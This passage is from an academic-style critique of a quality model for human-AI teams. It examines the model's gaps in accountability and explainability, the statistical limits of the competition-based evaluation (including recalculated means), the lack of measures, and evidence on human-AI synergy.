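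Liability also depends partly on the law, and the liable party may be outside the team. Akata and colleagues mention compulsory certification and strict liability for manufacturers, which makes a manufacturer liable even if it was not careless. In the warehouse case, the supplier is not a team member, so no attribute of the team could settle what the supplier owes. The team can still decide in advance who investigates an accident, who can stop the robots in the meantime and who deals with the injured person. A designer could check for these arrangements as easily as for clear roles.

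### Do other quality models fill the gaps?

Dell'Anna and colleagues call their list "not exhaustive" and advise designers to look for other attributes that their own case requires. They see their work as complementing quality models for AI, some of which already include explainability and controllability. A designer who used both kinds of model would have a reason to check whether Susan's diagnostic AI is explainable. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the list omits explainability, and it avoids duplicating other models.

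The answer works less well for the team as a whole, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a doctor. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that benchmarks rarely test whether explanations help a person who is trying to understand, trust or debug an AI during a shared task. They also list mutual explainability among the abilities that current benchmarks undervalue. Whether an explanation helps depends on the person, the AI and the task together. Dell’Anna and colleagues created a team-level model to capture properties of this kind, so their reasoning supports adding explainability to it.

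Accountability would need an addition at the same level. Metzger lists accountability as a criterion, but uses it to mean that people can easily isolate, understand and debug an agent's error. In the warehouse, this would help someone trace the collapse to the wrong weight limit. The team would still have to decide who traces the error and who answers for it.

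## How the model was tested and whether it can measure a team

In 2024, Dell'Anna and colleagues tested their attributes by asking people to imagine teams that have them and teams that lack them. They ran three competitions, at AAMAS, at HHAI (a conference on hybrid human-AI intelligence) and at a meeting of the Hybrid Intelligence Centre's consortium. In all, 57 people took part in 24 groups, with ten groups at the consortium meeting and seven at each conference.

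Each group received the definitions of the 16 refined attributes and descriptions of four HI teams. The first team helps a child with learning difficulties, and the second diagnoses Susan's illness. In the third, a scientist and an AI agent at a pharmaceutical company investigate whether a compound inhibits neurodegeneration. In the fourth, analysts and AI systems defend government websites against attacks from abroad.

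The entrants wrote two stories of up to 500 words, a best case and a worst case. The best case had to show a team working well because of at least one attribute, and the worst case had to show the trouble caused when at least one was missing. For each story, the entrants rated how much every attribute affected the outcome, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The organizers judged the entries and gave cash prizes of up to €500.

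### What the entrants wrote

In the 24 best cases, quality of group processes had the highest mean rating (3.73), followed by skills comprehensiveness (3.68), team structure transparency (3.66) and strengths and weaknesses transparency (3.65). In the 24 worst cases, mutual dependency rated highest (3.96), followed by team structure transparency (3.87) and strengths and weaknesses transparency (3.71). Autonomy had the lowest mean in the best cases (2.40) but a mean of 3.24 in the worst cases.

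Dell’Anna and colleagues also analysed the stories themselves and drew five findings from the ratings and the text together:

- Entrants saw shared knowledge of the team's structure, membership, skills and objectives as a way to give each task to the right member.
- They saw communication and coordination as the way to manage dependence between people and AI.
- They treated communication, shared objectives and autonomy as natural parts of teamwork, which add little when present but do considerable harm when absent.
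- They judged autonomy and proactivity mostly for the AI and not for the people.
- They described effectiveness as a result of what happened in the story, not as a cause.

The stories are most useful for showing where readers misunderstood the model. Entrants read autonomy as a trait of the AI despite its written definition. They often took members identifiability to mean knowing what each member is good at, which is a different attribute, and they tended to discuss norm transparency and norm awareness together. Designers may therefore see fewer than 16 separate ideas in the list. The analysis could also overstate how well entrants understood the model, because when they did not say which attribute a passage was about, the researchers chose the one whose definition fitted best.

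The finding about effectiveness creates a problem for the ratings, because entrants had to say how much effectiveness affected the outcome, and a team's effectiveness largely is the outcome. Quality of group processes scored highest in the best cases, but entrants mostly described it as a consequence of good teamwork, so its high score may mean only that the imagined teams did well. Dell'Anna and colleagues sensibly recommend separating effectiveness from the other attributes when designing experiments.

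A high rating also doesn't show whether a team had too little of an attribute or too much. The worst cases were supposed to describe a lack, but some entrants who wrote about mutual dependency described "an imbalance in dependency", in which people relied on the AI without checking it. In the cybersecurity stories, dependence could also slow urgent decisions. Too much or too little autonomy caused problems as well. One entrant blamed "misplaced autonomy" for an AI's failure to correct itself, while in the cybersecurity stories too little autonomy wasted resources.

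### How much the ratings prove

Dell'Anna and colleagues conclude that all the attributes are relevant, because none had a mean of 1 in any use case. This test is very easy to pass, since a single entrant who gives an attribute a 2 lifts its mean above 1.

The rules also encouraged high ratings. Entrants had to base each story on at least one attribute and give at least one attribute a 4 or a 5. One of the jury's five criteria was how well a story showed the attributes' impact, and the rules of HI Comp reserved the top mark for "far reaching and profound consequences". An entrant who considered the attributes unimportant could not say so in a valid entry.

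Low ratings are also hard to interpret because the online form set every attribute to 1 by default and required entrants to score only one of the 16. A rating of 1 can therefore mean that an attribute had no effect or that nobody rated it. In the seven worst-case stories about child education, for example, skills comprehensiveness had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The ratings must have been three 1s, one 3 and three 5s, so only one group reported the moderate effect that the mean suggests.

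The entrants were not a very independent sample either. Thirty of the 57 described themselves as very or extremely familiar with hybrid intelligence, and people who had taken part in the 2023 study could enter. The web page for the HHAI round, HI Comp (2024), lists seven entries, including two from the same pair of people. The total of 57 probably counts this pair twice, since 24 groups with the reported average of 2.37 members add up to 57.

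A comparison group would have made the competitions more informative. If half the entrants had written their stories without seeing the attributes, the researchers could have checked whether the list helped people notice risks they would otherwise have missed. The competitions also allowed entrants to propose their own attributes, which might have exposed gaps such as accountability, but the article does not discuss any proposals.

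#### Recalculating the means

The published overall means give each of the four use cases the same weight, although entrants chose some much more often than others. Among the worst cases, the two stories about the research team therefore count as much as the five about cybersecurity, the seven about child education or the ten about healthcare.

This matters most for mutual dependency, the top attribute in the worst cases. Its means for the four use cases were 5, 3.14, 2.9 and 4.8, which gives the published figure:

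(5 + 3.14 + 2.9 + 4.8) / 4 = 3.96

If every story counts equally, the result is lower:

(2 × 5 + 7 × 3.14 + 10 × 2.9 + 5 × 4.8) / 24 = 3.54

Dell’Anna and colleagues do not report this second figure. The table below applies the same recalculation to eight of the attributes.

| Attribute | Best case, published | Best case, recalculated | Worst case, published | Worst case, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
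| Quality of group processes | 3.73 | 3.71 | 2.85 | 2.92 |
| Skills comprehensiveness | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.00 | 2.96 |
| Team structure transparency | 3.66 | 3.46 | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Strengths and weaknesses transparency | 3.65 | 3.50 | 3.71 | 3.42 |
| Mutual dependency | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.96 | 3.54 |
| Communication mechanisms | 3.53 | 3.58 | 3.55 | 3.38 |
| Objectives transparency | 3.06 | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.08 |
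| Autonomy | 2.40 | 2.71 | 3.24 | 3.42 |

Weighting use cases equally is reasonable for describing an average use case, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few stories. If each story counts equally instead, team structure transparency, rather than mutual dependency, ranks first in the worst cases. Autonomy still ranks last in the best cases, though less clearly. Its published mean depends heavily on three cybersecurity stories, where its ratings were 1, 1 and 2.

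Neither set of means supports a precise ranking. The ratings for a typical attribute have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a mean of 24 ratings has a standard error of about 0.3. The four highest published means in the best cases differ by only 0.08.

The figures also contradict part of the finding that communication, shared objectives and autonomy matter mainly when they are absent. Communication has almost the same published mean in the best cases (3.53) as in the worst (3.55), and its recalculated mean is higher in the best cases. Objectives transparency is 0.2 higher in the worst cases in the published figures, but no higher in the recalculated ones. The example given for objectives is the research team, where the mean was 2.75 in four best cases and 4 in only two worst cases. Only autonomy differs sizeably under both methods, and the unset ratings could account for some of that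 difference, since the best-case stories generally did not mention autonomy.

The competitions show that people can use the attributes to write about different teams and describe specific ways those teams might fail. This is useful evidence for a design checklist. But the entrants invented both the teams and the outcomes, so their ratings record what they believe about teamwork. Eisele's study went further by comparing survey scores with the performance of 33 real human teams.

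### Eight measures for three attributes

A designer needs quality measures as well as attributes to evaluate a real team. Dell'Anna and colleagues recommend eight measures, which are the TDS's seven measures of effectiveness with the one for the quality of group processes and interactions split in two.

| Refined attribute | Recommended measures |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Users' satisfaction; appropriateness of the strategy; knowledge and skills |
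| Quality of group processes | Quality of group processes; quality of interactions |
| Members satisfaction | Satisfaction with relations; opportunities to grow; general satisfaction |

The eight refined attributes that have measures all belong to effectiveness. The other 13, from team structure transparency to norm awareness, have none. A designer can ask whether a warehouse team has clear roles, but the model provides no way to score the answer or compare it with another warehouse's.

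Even the eight metrics are mostly names for things to measure, and one has the same name as the attribute it is meant to measure. The group has not tested any of them on a working HI team. The TDS has statements that people can rate, but a designer would still have to decide whether an AI member should rate them too and how to combine its ratings with the people's.

Some attributes would be fairly easy to measure. To score team structure transparency, a researcher could ask each worker separately who may stop a robot and count how many answer correctly. The researcher could then have a supervisor and a visitor give the robot conflicting orders and see whom it obeys. Mutual dependency and autonomy would be harder to measure, because the competition stories suggest that a team can have too much of either. Their scores would need a target range that suits the task, and adding up all 16 scores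 would make little sense.

Metzger points out that to measure collaboration, people must run the process and observe how the team behaves and performs. Metzger plans to test whether scores based on an agent's specification predict good collaboration later. A similar test would suit the quality model, because a written list of roles shows only what the designers intended.

Quality of group processes is also difficult to measure because its definition is about improvement over time, which a single measurement cannot capture. In a podcast interview, Thriving on Overload's *Davide Dell’Anna on hybrid intelligence, guidelines for human-AI teams* (2026), Dell'Anna called measuring a team's effectiveness "still an open question to some extent". He said researchers often stop after a few interactions because longer experiments take more resources.

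The group plans to find measures for the remaining attributes and build a diagnostic tool that scores HI teams. It also plans to repeat its evaluations with members of the teams. This would bring the model closer to the TDS.

### Does the team beat its best member?

The model's most serious gap is that it does not measure synergy, a team result better than the best result of its human or AI members working alone. In the same interview, Dell'Anna described hybrid intelligence as people and AI achieving "superior outcomes than either the human or the AI operating in isolation". But the model defines task performance as the satisfaction of the team's users, and none of its eight measures compares the team with its members. A team could therefore score well on task performance even if it would do better without one of its members.

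This happens often in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. When the researchers removed outliers, this gap shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

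Only 54 experiments allowed the comparison with the better member, while 451 compared the combination with people alone. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average does not predict how a particular team will perform. It does show that an improvement over people alone, which would probably please a team's users, is poor evidence of synergy.

Suppose Susan's doctors correctly diagnose 70 out of 100 test cases by themselves, the AI diagnoses 85, and together they diagnose 80. Patients who previously saw only the doctors have good reason to be satisfied, but a synergy test would give a score of 80 − 85 = −5. This would show that something is going wrong, perhaps that the doctors overrule the AI too often when it is right. The attributes could then help find the cause. If the doctors don't know which diseases the AI recognizes reliably, for example, the team lacks strengths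 and weaknesses transparency.

Even if the score were negative, a hospital might keep the doctors because it wants a person to take responsibility for the diagnosis or to notice when the AI fails in an unfamiliar case. The score would at least show how much accuracy the hospital loses by keeping them. Kulveit and colleagues make synergy the focus of their proposal for evaluating human-AI teams. Dell'Anna and colleagues could add it as a ninth measure without changing the other attributes.

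Such a test could also show which attributes matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the entrants' view that good teams give each task to the right member. They also found that AI helped people more when it provided explanations, but the quality model has no separate attribute for explanations. Both results are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work or provide explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

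Riedl and Weidmann (2026) examined one such link more closely in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. The weaker model Llama-3.1-8B got only 39% right alone, but people who worked with it did better than people alone.

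The researchers estimated each person's ability to work alone separately from their ability to work with AI. They then scored people's messages to the AI for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew. People who did this more were better at working with the AI but no better at working alone. Considering what the AI knows is close to strengths and weaknesses transparency, so the result supports the idea that this attribute helps a team perform. However, the evidence is a correlation, and it comes from people who each answered test questions with one AI. Both AI models are also old, and people would have much less room to improve on a current model's answers to questions like these.

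### Experts try the model on AI agents

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026), presented at AAMAS in May 2026, describes a workshop that gave the quality model another trial. Fifteen experts on human-AI teams watched a video of Operator, an OpenAI agent from 2025 that carries out tasks on websites. They imagined working for a company that wanted to make a similar agent a better teammate, and used existing design guidelines to write requirements for it. They then judged how much these requirements would contribute to each of the model's attributes.

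The comparison exposed a weakness in the existing guidelines, which mostly covered what the AI should be able to do. They included little about the human member, such as how a person could adapt to the agent's behaviour over time. Dell'Anna and colleagues created the model to reveal this kind of omission, and the experts found it while working on a practical design task. This finding is better evidence of the model's usefulness than the competition ratings, although all five researchers who ran the workshop had also worked on the model.

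But the experts also doubted that it was helpful to analyse the team as a whole, because people and AI agents behave differently and need different things. They preferred guidelines for individual members. Dell'Anna and colleagues already advise designers to choose different attributes for different types of member, which partly answers this objection.

Synergy and shared knowledge, however, cannot be divided up by type of member. For example, a worker may expect robots to give way in narrow aisles while a robot follows the opposite rule. Each has a clear rule, so the problem appears only when someone compares the two. Instructions work best when they tell a particular member what to do, but an evaluation also has to examine how the members work together.

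Yurrita and colleagues combined the workshop's ideas with recommendations from 93 papers to produce 24 guidelines, each meant for the AI agent, the person working with it, the team's designer or the organization. Other experts found the guidelines more relevant to workplaces than to consumer services. One asked "Who is the team here?" about a travel assistant.
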